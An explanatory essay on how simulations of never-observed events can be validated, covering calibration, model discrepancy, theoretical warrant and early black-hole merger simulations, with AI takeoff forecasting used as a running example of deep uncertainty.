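# Validating simulations of events that have never been observed, such as AI takeoff

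## What validation means when there is nothing to compare with

A computer simulation is a program that calculates how a mathematical model of a system would behave. It takes the state of the system at one moment, calculates the state a moment later, and repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* traces the method to meteorology and nuclear physics in the years just after the Second World War, and fields from astrophysics to economics now depend on it. Researchers often use simulations to predict things they have not yet measured, and they can usually check the predictions later, as they do with weather forecasts. Other simulations concern events that nobody has ever observed, such as a large nuclear war or artificial intelligence (AI) improving itself at a runaway pace. People still have to decide how far to believe these simulations.

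### A bowling ball and a tower

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example, such as this one from the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), an American study of how to measure the errors of simulations. Someone wants to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but their tower is only 60 metres high. The *simulation model*, the set of equations or rules that the computer runs, includes only a constant acceleration g, so a ball dropped from height h lands after t = √(2h/g) seconds. If g is known only to lie between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, the ball could take anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds to fall 100 metres.

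*Verification* means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Here that is easy, because the experimenters can compare the program's output with the exact formula. *Calibration* means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits known data. The experimenters drop the ball from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, time each fall to within about 0.2 seconds, and keep the values of g that fit. Calibration alone narrows the forecast for 100 metres to roughly a sixth of a second either way. *Validation* means checking that the model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose. The experimenters drop the ball from 60 metres, a height they left out of the calibration, and the measured time agrees well with the prediction.

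The 100-metre forecast is still an *extrapolation*, a use of the model outside the range of conditions in which anyone has tested it. The National Research Council concedes that even in this toy case there is no formal way to say how much the success at 60 metres should increase confidence in the forecast for 100. The model leaves out air resistance, which does little harm for a bowling ball because the air barely slows it. With a basketball, calibration would compensate for some of the drag by setting g too low. The model might then fit reasonably well at low heights, but its error would grow with the height of the drop.

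A simulation of an event that has never happened can still be verified, since verification concerns only the program and its equations. It can also be calibrated if there are data on something related. But its output can't be compared with the event itself. In *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016) base their approach on whether a system is observable, that is, whether anyone can collect data on how it behaves. If nobody can, they conclude, high confidence in the model is usually out of reach. They recommend exploring the model's behaviour as thoroughly as possible, with experts judging whether its outputs move in the right direction by a reasonable amount, and comparing the model with other valid models.

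Expert judgment and comparison with a valid model are both weaker substitutes for observation when the event has no precedent, because the experts have not seen it either and there may be no valid model to compare with. Several unvalidated models might agree, but Sornette, Davis and colleagues point out in *Algorithm for Model Validation* that comparing programs can at best help someone choose one of them, and cannot establish that the chosen one is right about the world.

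### Three reasons for having no data

Data can be missing because the event has not happened yet, as with AI takeoff. If takeoff happens, it will produce observations, but perhaps too late to be much use for forecasting it.

In other cases, such as nuclear war or the catastrophic misuse of a technology like the deliberate release of an engineered disease, people must not allow the event to occur. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker remarks in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that nobody wants to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether a model of the spreading radioactive material was any good. Scientists can test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor sits among hills, a good result there is only weak support. Also, if people heed a forecast of disaster and prevent the disaster, nobody can test the forecast.

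Finally, the event or place may be out of reach. We cannot send an instrument to the surface of a black hole and get measurements back. Physicists have instead built "dumb holes", fluids in which part of the flow moves faster than sound, so that sound waves cannot escape from it. The mathematics of the two systems is similar in important respects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the fluid as a simulation of the black hole even though no computer is involved. How far the fluid can support conclusions about the black hole depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that the similarity holds where nobody can observe it.

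The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Climate scientists project the future under several paths of greenhouse gas emissions. At most one of those paths will occur, so most of the projections can never be tested directly. If a government decided to prevent an AI takeoff, the takeoff would move from the category of events that have not happened yet to that of events that must not happen.

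### What agreement with data can prove

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that the trouble with validation starts long before the data run out. At the time, American agencies wanted "validated" models of how contaminants would move at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed storage site for high-level nuclear waste.

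They start from the claim that proof is possible only in a closed system, where the formal description includes everything that affects the outcome. For example, a person might say that if it rains tomorrow she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false. Natural systems are open in the same way. A groundwater model needs values for the rock's properties at every point, but hydrologists have measurements from only a few points, usually at a much smaller scale than the model's cells. They fill the gaps with assumptions. If the output then disagrees with observation, it may be impossible to tell which assumption was wrong.

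Oreskes and colleagues think that a match between a model's output and observations leaves us in a worse position, in one respect, than a mismatch. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel without anyone noticing. Concluding from a match that the model is true is like knowing that a woman works at home when it rains, finding her at home working, and inferring that it must be raining. Observations can *confirm* a model, more strongly as they become more numerous and varied, but always only partially.

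Oreskes and colleagues are also sceptical of a common way of testing models. Hydrologists would tune a model on half of the data and check it against the other half. The second half usually did not fit, so they tuned the model again, which turned the check into more calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

The logical part of this argument applies to every empirical claim, including the one about the bowling ball, so it can't be used to tell good extrapolations from bad ones. The track record they cite is more troubling. Anderson and Woessner had reviewed five studies that compared the forecasts of groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in conditions. Several of the models had been fitted to records too short to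 show the range of conditions that could arise. Five studies in one field is a small sample, but these models had data, and hydrologists had studied this kind of system for decades.

Parker also worries about overconfidence and thinks that talk of confirming a model adds to it. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false in many respects, because they simplified it on purpose. If a good fit "confirms the model" in general, users will start to trust its other outputs too, including those that the simplifications make unreliable. She proposes instead testing the hypothesis that the model is *adequate for a purpose*. In the stronger of her two definitions, a model is adequate when people who use it in a given way, in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. The weaker definition requires only that they achieve it on a particular occasion.

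Whether a model is adequate depends on what it is used for. A climate model without any internal ocean dynamics is inadequate for studying how those dynamics will change, whatever its other merits. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose? (2022)* describes a less extreme case, in which climate scientists excluded some CMIP6 models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

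Asking whether a model is adequate for a purpose helps in one way when the event is unobserved, because the purpose can be modest. A model that is very bad at predicting when an AI takeoff will happen might still be adequate for finding out which of the takeoff's causes deserves more study. But there is still nothing to compare the model with. Parker's stronger definition of adequacy concerns what *would* happen across uses of a certain type, and she notes that a model can meet it even if nobody ever uses the model in that way. It is hard to see how anyone could sample such uses when the event has never happened.

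Parker gives an example of what people do instead, using a water model for the Rhine delta. Haasnoot and colleagues wanted to rank policies for dealing with flood and drought up to the end of the century. They checked the model against past lake levels, more complex models, and the opinions of experts and local stakeholders on whether, for instance, altered dikes reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. They then judged the model adequate, but Parker observes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

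Sornette and colleagues offer a way of adding such checks up. In their view Oreskes and her co-authors restated something that statisticians have long known: a test can reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it, but never prove it. Trust grows as a model survives more tests. They write V for the amount of trust and multiply it after each test by a factor F. In the version that they use for their examples,

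F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴

The ratio p/q expresses how well the model accounts for the observation compared with all its rivals together. The number c expresses how novel and important the test is. The function tanh climbs from 0 and levels off at 1, so that a single success can raise trust by a factor of about three at most. With the values that they suggest for p/q and c, the formula gives these multipliers:

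| Fit of the model | Marginally useful test (c = 1) | Substantially new test (c = 10) | Important new test (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (p/q = 10) | 1.16 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Marginal (p/q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor (p/q = 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

Under the formula, repeating an easy success hardly raises trust, and a failure lowers trust far more than a success raises it. Sornette and colleagues apply the formula to quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles, and count seven successes, most of them in experiments where the theory's predictions had looked absurd. The seven successes together multiply trust by about 1,400. One poor fit on an important new test would divide it by about 2,400, which is enough to cancel the whole gain.

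The arithmetic looks more objective than it is, because experts have to choose c by judgement, and the paper acknowledges that they will disagree. It identifies the fundamental problem as how to rate the relevance of a test whose conditions do not overlap with those of the decision at hand, which is the whole problem for events that have never happened. A test's novelty does not show that it is relevant. Dropping the bowling ball into a lake would be a very novel test, but the experimenters would learn little from it about a 100-metre fall through air. The scheme is therefore best read as a record of somebody's reasons, each of which can be disputed. *Validation in Simulation*, a survey of philosophical positions on the subject, reaches a similar conclusion, treating validation as an ethical matter in which modellers must argue responsibly for their model's warrant.

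### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

In the tower example, not knowing g is *parameter uncertainty*, which means the modeller does not know the right values for the numbers in the model. Not knowing whether air matters is *structural uncertainty*, which means the modeller does not know whether the model has the right equations and causes. Modellers usually handle parameter uncertainty by running the model many times with different inputs and looking at the spread of the results. This does not help when the model omits a cause, because every run omits it.

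The National Research Council uses an example to separate randomness from lack of knowledge that also illustrates the difference here. Suppose one in ten of the weapons a factory makes, at random, does not work. Now suppose instead that every weapon is built correctly, but the design rests on speculative, untestable science that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Any single weapon is equally likely to fail in both cases, but about nine-tenths of the first stockpile works, while the second works either entirely or not at all. Structural error resembles the second case because it affects every run of a simulation, so a narrow spread of results does not protect against it.

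*Deep uncertainty* means that people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or how to value the outcomes. A single probability for the event then depends mostly on whose model produced it. Analysts can still do a *sensitivity analysis* to measure how much the output depends on each assumption. Some use robust decision making to look for policies that do tolerably well under many rival models.

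### AI takeoff and the borrowed evidence of a theory

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, whether quickly or slowly. The idea rests on a feedback loop, since AI systems could come to do AI research. Better systems would do more of this research, faster, and so produce still better systems. If software research alone kept progress accelerating, with no increase in computing hardware, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Progress could also stop accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

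Modellers can calibrate on data from AI-assisted research, but those data come from before takeoff, when people still set the research priorities, supervise the work and do part of it themselves. A speed-up measured under those conditions may not hold once AI systems do nearly all the thinking. Progress might then be limited by something that hardly mattered before, such as the computing time that experiments take. Or removing human delays might make progress faster than anything in the record. A model can fit today's data closely and still be wrong about either effect.

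Trusting a simulation of an event that has never been observed requires a reason to expect the same causes to work in the same way outside the range where the model was tested. Objecting that this is extrapolation is not enough, because a complex model has so many inputs that virtually every new problem lies outside the tested range in some direction. The National Research Council notes that, outside very simple settings, nobody has a satisfactory definition of where extrapolation begins.

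Newtonian mechanics, rather than the five timings, gives us an excellent reason to believe the prediction about the bowling ball, because physicists have tested it on a vast range of other moving bodies. *Theoretical warrant* is the reason that a well-tested theory gives for believing a prediction derived from it. Arnold (2018), in *Validation of Computer Simulations from a Kuhnian Perspective*, holds that validation always has to include an empirical component, since a computer makes no observations of its own. Theoretical warrant need not conflict with that, but its observations come from the theory's tests on other things.

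Few simulations consist of theory alone, as the philosopher Eric Winsberg has stressed in his work on where their credibility comes from. Where established theory does not settle what happens, modellers add a *closure assumption*, a less reliable rule that fills the gap. For example, a climate model whose grid is too coarse to contain a cloud may use a rule linking average cloudiness to average humidity. The theory's past success does not automatically support such a rule, yet the forecast may depend on it. Predictions from an AI takeoff model are even harder to justify, because modellers have no counterpart to Newtonian mechanics to start from. Other simulations fall between the falling ball and AI takeoff, combining tested theory and stopgaps in different proportions. For all of them, modellers need to establish when a theory's success elsewhere justifies a prediction about the new case.

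## How an established theory can support a simulation's predictions

Modellers have to turn a theory into a program before a computer can run it. They simplify the theory's laws, fill the gaps with closure assumptions, turn the equations into arithmetic, write code that does the arithmetic, and choose values for the parameters. Scientists have tested the laws many times, but nobody has tested the resulting simulation. How much the theory supports the simulation's predictions therefore depends on how the modellers carried out these steps.

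### From the laws to the result

Galaxy formation, for example, is too slow for anyone to watch. Kadowaki (2022) notes in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation* that a telescope pointed at one galaxy for all of human history would have recorded only a brief moment of its life. Astrophysicists therefore simulate the process, starting from the laws of gravity and gas motion.

Theory supports a simulation's predictions most strongly when the simulation is built on established physical laws, although the laws need not be exactly true. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, point out that people routinely use Newtonian mechanics while knowing it to be strictly false. Its predictions are still valid when its errors don't significantly affect the quantity being predicted. So we need to ask whether physicists have tested the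 laws under conditions like those of the new case.

The *simplified equations* come next. Much of a galaxy's gravity comes from invisible dark matter, which the simulation replaces with a much coarser collection of bodies that attract one another. The theory still supports the simulation's predictions after such a simplification if modellers can use the theory itself to show that the missing detail makes little difference. For the bowling ball, physicists can calculate the drag and find that it is small. Modellers make other simplifications without this justification, only because the computer would otherwise take too long.

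A galaxy simulation cannot resolve the small-scale processes involved in star formation, exploding stars and magnetic fields, so it uses rules called *closure assumptions* to represent them. Only their own tests and whatever physics went into them support these rules.

The *numerical method* replaces smooth change in space and time with finite steps. Frigg and Reiss warn in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that this can change the mathematical character of the equations so much that the theory may no longer support the results. In some cases the answer keeps changing however fine the grid. Modellers keep the theory's support by showing that the answer stops changing as they shrink the steps, and that the method reproduces exact solutions in the special cases where these exist. Kadowaki thinks some numerical errors may be inevitable in a simulation as complicated as that of a galaxy, and that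 the modeller may have to choose which kinds to accept. Small errors in the equations themselves can also grow as a simulation runs, which is a concern with climate models.

If there is a mistake in the *code*, the theory no longer supports the simulation's predictions at all, even if every earlier step was sound. Comparing programs does help here, because agreement between programs written by separate teams is decent evidence that neither team made a serious programming mistake.

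*Parameter values* remain justified when someone has measured them independently of the simulation, as with the speed of light. Calibrating them inside the simulation is riskier because the fitted values can absorb errors from every earlier step.

Finally, a simulation usually produces many results, and they don't all depend on the same assumptions. In a galaxy simulation, the large-scale distribution of dark matter depends mostly on gravity, whereas the number of stars depends directly on the rule for star formation. An established theory of gravity can therefore support the first result without supporting the second.

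### What Winsberg thinks the techniques contribute

In *Sanctioning Models*, Winsberg (1999) argues that applying a theory through a complex model needs its own justification when nobody can solve the model's equations on paper. Philosophers of science used to treat this step as a deduction, which would need none. In this and later papers, he describes modellers as starting from theory, with little help from data because they use simulations where data are sparse. They combine the theory with approximations, idealisations and sometimes "falsifications", which are assumptions that directly contradict it.

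Theory therefore guides the simulation without determining it. For example, when modellers divide a fluid into a grid, no theory specifies which mathematical function they should use for the energy inside a cell. Two competent teams could build different simulations from the same laws, so the laws alone can't justify trusting either one. Winsberg holds that trust also comes from the model-building techniques, which gain credibility from their record in earlier work.

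A numerical method that has handled shock waves well in hundreds of simulations probably deserves some trust in the next one. But a record of success comes from particular conditions. If a rule for star formation has worked only in galaxies like ours, its record is weak support for using it in a very different galaxy. We should be least willing to assume that a record carries over when the simulated event has no precedent.

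Frigg and Reiss reply that these are old problems about models, and that little about them is specific to computers. Researchers have always studied one thing to learn about another, as when they test drugs on mice or put a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel. Physicists who work with pencil and paper also use approximations that do not follow from theory, and Frigg and Reiss give the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus as an example.

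Frigg and Reiss also point out that a simulation doesn't become credible just because someone built it the way Winsberg describes. Real-business-cycle models, which economists use to explain booms and recessions, start from the theory of market equilibrium and add approximations that neither theory nor data can settle, but many economists distrust their results. Winsberg replied that he hadn't meant to claim otherwise. He had meant that any account of why simulations deserve belief has to make sense of how people build them.

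The two sides also disagree about verification and validation. Winsberg observes that modellers of very complex systems can rarely show by mathematics alone that their program has solved the equations accurately, so they test the equations and numerical method together against known facts about the real system. Frigg and Reiss accept this but insist that verification and validation are still separate questions. If the test fails, nobody knows whether the equations or the calculation is wrong, and if it passes, an error in one may have cancelled an error in the other. Such a test bears on several assumptions at once, which philosophers call the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem.

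Kadowaki sides partly with Winsberg. He surveyed a sample of galaxy-formation programs from two decades and found that their developers had not built up a standard set of verification tests, as they would have if they had followed the textbook procedure. Astrophysicists design such tests both to certify a single program and to explore which kinds of program work. He concludes that physical and numerical evidence can legitimately support each other.

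Frigg and Reiss doubt that simulations raise new philosophical problems, whereas Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, conclude from their review that several features set simulations apart. But Frigg and Reiss agree with Winsberg that part of a simulation's credibility comes from the theory behind it, and that the transformations needed to run it on a computer put this credibility at risk. They also agree that we have less reason to extend a package to a new domain if we don't know why it works. If two errors cancel under the tested conditions, there is no reason to expect them to cancel under others. For an event that has never happened, this is a more serious worry than an error that shows up in the tests.

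### How calibrating a wrong model produces a confident mistake

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses a deliberately trivial example to show what can go wrong with parameter values. The figures below come from *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014), a set of lecture slides about the same work.

A simple machine turns an amount of effort x into an amount of work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work if it lost nothing. The true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and its actual output is

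y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At low effort the two formulas nearly agree, but at x = 4 the model with the true β gives 2.6 and the machine delivers about 2.17. An engineer who doesn't know about the losses measures the output at several levels of effort, with random measurement error, and fits a straight line through the origin. The table shows the resulting estimates of β. The number after each ± sign is the standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the engineer should be if the model is right.

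| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

One estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value by luck. The others are too low, and taking more measurements only shrinks the stated uncertainty around the wrong value. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the true value lies about 17 standard deviations from the estimate, so the engineer would consider the true value practically impossible. The estimate also depends on where the engineer measured, because a straight line needs a different slope to fit different parts of a curve.

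Suppose the engineer has 91 measurements from the middle column and wants to predict the output at x = 6. The model gives 3.43, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 from the uncertainty in β, but the machine actually delivers 3.0. Using the true value of β would make the prediction worse (0.65 × 6 = 3.9), because the estimated value partly compensates for the missing friction. Measuring a parameter independently therefore does not ensure an accurate prediction if the equation omits a cause that matters in the new conditions.

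O'Hagan's second example is closer to forecasting an event before it happens. An object placed in a hot medium that is itself cooling heats up and then cools down. The model for its temperature at time t is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), which has roughly the right shape but is not the true curve. The true temperature peaks at 12.2 when t = 2.24. Calibrated on 91 measurements taken before t = 1, while the object is still warming, the model predicts a peak of 19.4 (standard deviation 1.55) at t = 5.0 (standard deviation 0.47). Calibrated on measurements up to t = 4, which include the peak, it predicts a peak of 11.85 at t = 2.52. The model had fitted the early data, but those data contained very little information about the peak.

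### Adding a term for the model's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed the standard remedy. They write each observation as

observation = model output + δ(x) + measurement error

where δ(x) is the *model discrepancy*, the difference between reality and the model's output when its parameters have their true or best values. Nobody knows what δ looks like, so they represent it with a *Gaussian process*, which is a way of assigning probabilities to whole curves. Before seeing any data, the modeller typically treats smooth curves that stay near zero as the most probable. The data then change these probabilities, along with those of the parameters.

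When O'Hagan adds such a discrepancy term to the simple machine, the estimate of β becomes much more uncertain, and more data no longer produce false confidence. Predictions between the measured points become accurate and improve with more data, but the estimate still misses the true β. Far beyond the measured range, no data constrain the discrepancy term, so it returns to zero and the forecast follows the calibrated straight line. The forecast's margin of error is wide there, but may still be too narrow.

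The data cannot determine how much of the machine's output to attribute to the model and how much to the model's error. Whether β is set to 0.5, 0.65 or 0.9, some curve δ(x) makes the sum of the two match the output exactly. Even unlimited measurements between 0 and 4 would establish only the sum, and only in that range. Li and Xiong (2022) stress in *Physical Parameter Calibration* that this matters for physical parameters, which have a meaning outside the model. A tuning parameter, by contrast, has no true value beyond whatever makes the model fit best.

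Discrepancy terms are still popular. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), an overview, recommends them as a way to avoid attributing structural errors to the parameters. In a worked example in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026), a discrepancy term widens the estimate of the strength of gravity until it includes the real value. This helps, but the wider range includes the truth only if the prior assumptions about the discrepancy δ are roughly right, and those assumptions were wrong in the simple machine example.

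Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only when they gave the computer realistic information about the discrepancy. O'Hagan lists the conditions they imposed on the discrepancy curve: it is zero when there is no effort, starts out flat, and slopes downward at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. This means the machine loses nothing at first, and its losses then grow. An engineer who understands friction could know this without measuring the machine. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes that when a model is systematically wrong, knowing the form of its error beforehand is the only way to reduce the bias in its parameters.

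Li and Xiong try to assume less. They split the discrepancy into a part due to the model's simplifications and a part due to wrong parameter values, and show that the data can determine the parameters if the modeller first states the average value of the part due to simplification. In their test case the model is y = θx and reality is y = 3x + sin(2πx), for x between 0 and 1. Fitting the line by least squares, the usual method, would give θ ≈ 2.52 even with unlimited data. Li and Xiong assume that the error due to simplification averages zero, and with 31 measurements and little noise their estimates of θ average 2.997.

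The assumption is exactly true in that example because a sine wave averages zero over a full cycle. It would be false for the simple machine, where assuming an average error of zero for efforts between 0 and 4 would force β to about 0.57, hardly better than the naive fit. A method that needs less outside information still fails when that information is wrong. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) uses a similar split and also relies on constraints that the modeller imposes in advance.

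Extrapolation requires even more, because the modeller has to know how the error behaves where there are no data. O'Hagan calls this "seriously challenging".

### Testing the unreliable part where there are data

Oliver and colleagues can meet this demand for some physical systems by attaching the discrepancy term to the model's closure assumptions instead of to its output. If the theory in the model, such as the conservation of energy, is not in doubt, the closure assumptions are the only source of modelling error.

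This solves a problem with the method of Kennedy and O'Hagan. Suppose that engineers have measured a system's position but need to predict its greatest speed. A correction fitted to the positions does not tell them how to correct the speed, and they can't fit a second correction without measurements of speed. Oliver and colleagues write the uncertain quantity inside the theory as τ + ε, where τ is the closure assumption and ε its error. The reliable theory then determines both outputs from the same uncertain quantity:

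- observed output = Y(u, τ + ε)
- predicted output = Q(u, τ + ε)

Here u is the state of the system, which the engineers calculate from τ + ε using the theory, and Y and Q are the rules for calculating the two outputs from u. Whatever the engineers learn about ε from the observed output also applies to the predicted output.

The procedure has three stages. In *calibration*, modellers use data to estimate the parameters of the closure assumption and of its error. In *validation*, they check whether each available observation is a plausible outcome of the model, given all the model's uncertainties. They calculate the probability, according to the model, of an outcome less plausible than the one observed, and reject the model if that probability is below a threshold such as 5 or 1 per cent. In *predictive assessment*, they ask whether the tests covered what matters to the prediction.

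Oliver and colleagues demonstrate this on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device in which a fluid resists the motion. Newton's second law is the reliable theory. The closure assumptions are that the spring's force is proportional to its stretch, with a constant k, and that the damper's force is proportional to the speed, with a constant c. The task is to predict the greatest speed of a mass of 5 units from the positions of masses of 1 and 2 units at one-second intervals. A computer generated this data using a slightly different system in which, unknown to the imagined modeller, the fluid warms up as the mass moves, so c changes over time.

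Suppose first that the modeller trusts both closure assumptions and calibrates k and c on the lighter mass. The estimate of k is 2.95, close to the true value of 3, and the fitted motion looks good. But at three of the nine observation times, an outcome as implausible as the observed one had a probability of about one in a million or less under the fitted model. Although the model's errors are small, the modeller has to reject it because there is no way to tell how large the errors would be for a mass of 5.

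Now suppose the modeller suspects the damper but doesn't know what is wrong with it. The modeller can let c vary at random and find how much variation the data require, but Oliver and colleagues hold that this still doesn't justify a prediction for the heavier mass. Without a hypothesis about the cause, the modeller can't tell whether a heavier mass would need more variation or less.

Finally, suppose someone notices that the damper gets warm. A fluid's viscosity changes with temperature, which would explain why c varies. A heavier mass loses its energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less, and so should c. If this is right, the variation in c fitted to the lighter mass will be larger than the heavier one needs, and the prediction will be conservative.

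The modeller can test this hypothesis. After calibration on the mass of 1, every observation of both masses is plausible under the model. Recalibrating on the mass of 2 alone reduces the best-fitting standard deviation of c from about 0.041 to 0.023, as the hypothesis predicts. The modeller then makes the prediction for a mass of 5, and the true value has a reasonable probability under the model.

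The equations, the data and the random variation in c are the same whether or not anyone has noticed the warm damper. The extrapolation becomes reasonable only because the modeller knows something about the cause of the error and has tested that knowledge. With the simple machine, too, knowing how friction behaves was more useful than further measurements.

### What the tests have to cover

A model can make predictions about a new system even when its component assumptions stay within the range where they were tested. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a building whose shape and loads may never have been tested. The closure assumption that relates stress to strain in steel depends on local conditions, such as how far each piece of steel stretches and how warm it is. If the simulation shows that the steel never stretches further than it has in laboratory tests, the assumption stays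 within its tested range, while Newtonian mechanics accounts for the new shape. If the simulation shows the steel stretching further, nobody should trust its predictions.

Modellers must also do a sensitivity analysis to find out whether the prediction depends on something the tests could not check. No further test is necessary if it depends heavily on the speed of light, but if it depends on the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, and every test would have come out the same with a different rate, then passing them all is no reason to believe the prediction.

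Engineers sometimes arrange their tests in a pyramid. The bottom level has many cheap experiments that each isolate one closure assumption, and these are best for calibration. Higher levels have fewer, messier experiments that combine several assumptions, and the top has tests of systems as complex as the real one. The top matters because a closure assumption that works alone can fail in combination with others, perhaps because it depends on a variable that nobody thought to include, since it hardly changes in the laboratory. For an unprecedented event, at least the highest level of the pyramid is missing.

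The procedure offers no protection against a cause nobody has thought of. If the missing cause affects the prediction but none of the tests, the modellers will not discover that their tests were inadequate. Oliver and colleagues admit this, and also that the procedure may not detect a mistake in the theory they take for granted. Their example is favourable because they designed the hidden system themselves and gave the modeller the right clue. The groundwater modellers whose forecasts Anderson and Woessner reviewed fared worse, although the physics of flowing water was not in doubt.

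### Conditions for the transfer of warrant

A prediction can be more or less well supported, and a weakness matters only to the extent that the prediction depends on it. With that qualification, a theory's success elsewhere supports a simulation's prediction when the following conditions hold.

1. Scientists have tested the laws under the conditions that the prediction involves, or have an independent reason to think that the laws hold there. Analogue experiments, such as those with dumb holes, are an attempt to supply such a reason for places that nobody can reach.
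2. The theory itself yields an estimate of the error due to the simplifications, and that error is small for the quantity to be predicted.
3. Each closure assumption stays within its own tested range throughout the simulated event, however unusual the event as a whole may be.
4. The tests would probably have come out differently if any part that matters to the prediction had been wrong.
5. Modellers have evidence that numerical and programming errors are small, and this evidence does not consist only of a good match with data, since two errors could have cancelled.
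6. The parameter values come from independent measurements. If modellers had to calibrate them, they know what causes the remaining misfit and how it should change in the new conditions.
7. Somebody has tested the assembled simulation on a real system that is complex enough to reveal a missing cause. Where no such system exists, confidence that the list of causes is complete rests on the judgement of the people who drew it up.

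## Black holes: mergers simulated before any was seen, and radiation still unseen

A merger of two black holes comes unusually close to meeting these conditions. Black holes are regions of curved space and time, so a simulation of their merger needs only the equations for empty space from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The simulation needs no closure assumption, because there is no gas to represent, and it has nothing to calibrate. Lovelace, Lousto and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling the source of GW150914 with targeted numerical-relativity simulations*, describe a pair of black holes with seven numbers: the ratio of the masses and three components of spin for each hole. These numbers are properties of a particular pair, not adjustable parts of the theory.

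Anyone who simulated a black hole merger before one was observed was relying on Einstein's equations far outside the range in which they had been tested. Some of the best evidence for the equations came from pulsars, dense remnants of stars that send out regular radio pulses, in orbit around a companion. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Tests of general relativity with GW150914*, note that even in the most extreme of these pairs the stars move at about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light and will take another 85 million years to collide. Black holes reach about half the speed of light just before they merge.

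### The simulations of 2005

Nobody has an exact solution of Einstein's equations for two merging black holes. While the holes are far apart, physicists can use the post-Newtonian approximation, which starts from Newton's theory and adds corrections in powers of the orbital speed. After the merger, they can treat the new hole as a slightly disturbed version of the rotating black hole that Roy Kerr found as an exact solution in 1963. During this phase, called the ringdown, the hole gives off gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, at a few fixed frequencies that die away like the notes of a struck bell. *The Samurai Project* (2009), a comparison of simulation programs, explains that before 2005 theorists had to build predicted waveforms from these two approximations, neither of which covers the collision itself.

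Physicists had been trying to solve the full equations by computer since the 1960s. Frans Pretorius succeeded first, in early 2005. *Evolution of Binary Black Hole Spacetimes* describes his simulation of two equal holes through about one orbit, the merger and the ringdown. He cut each hole's interior out of the grid to avoid the singularity, where the equations break down. This is legitimate because nothing inside a black hole can affect the outside. Later that year two more groups, at the University of Texas at Brownsville and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, succeeded with a different method, keeping the interiors but choosing coordinates that never reach the singularity.

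The simulations predicted a wave that rises in pitch and strength as the black holes spiral together, peaks at the merger and then fades at a steady pitch. No one detected such a wave for another ten years.

### Checks that needed no observation

Pretorius ran the merger at three resolutions to see whether his answer *converged* as the grid became finer. The table gives masses in units of one initial hole's mass, and spin as a fraction of the maximum for a Kerr hole. The last row is the share of the initial mass that the waves carried away, measured at the closest of four distances.

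| Result | Low resolution | Medium resolution | High resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final mass | 1.77 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Final spin | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mass radiated | 7.1% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

Pretorius's figures had not yet settled, and he claimed only that the waves carried off roughly 5 per cent of the mass. His grid was coarser further from the holes, which artificially weakened the waves, and at the greatest distance even the best run gave 2.3 per cent. He couldn't refine the whole grid, because doubling the resolution everywhere takes 16 times as much computing and his largest runs already took months. The other groups soon did better. In the Goddard simulations, the waveforms from the two finest grids differed by about 1 per cent or less.

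Einstein's equations also provide a consistency check on simulations. Some of the equations describe how space changes from one moment to the next, and the rest are *constraints* that must hold at every moment. An exact solution that satisfies the constraints at the start satisfies them at all later times, but rounding and finite steps make a computed solution gradually violate them. Pretorius added terms to the equations that push the solution back toward satisfying the constraints. These terms are zero whenever the constraints hold, so they control the numerical error without changing the theory.

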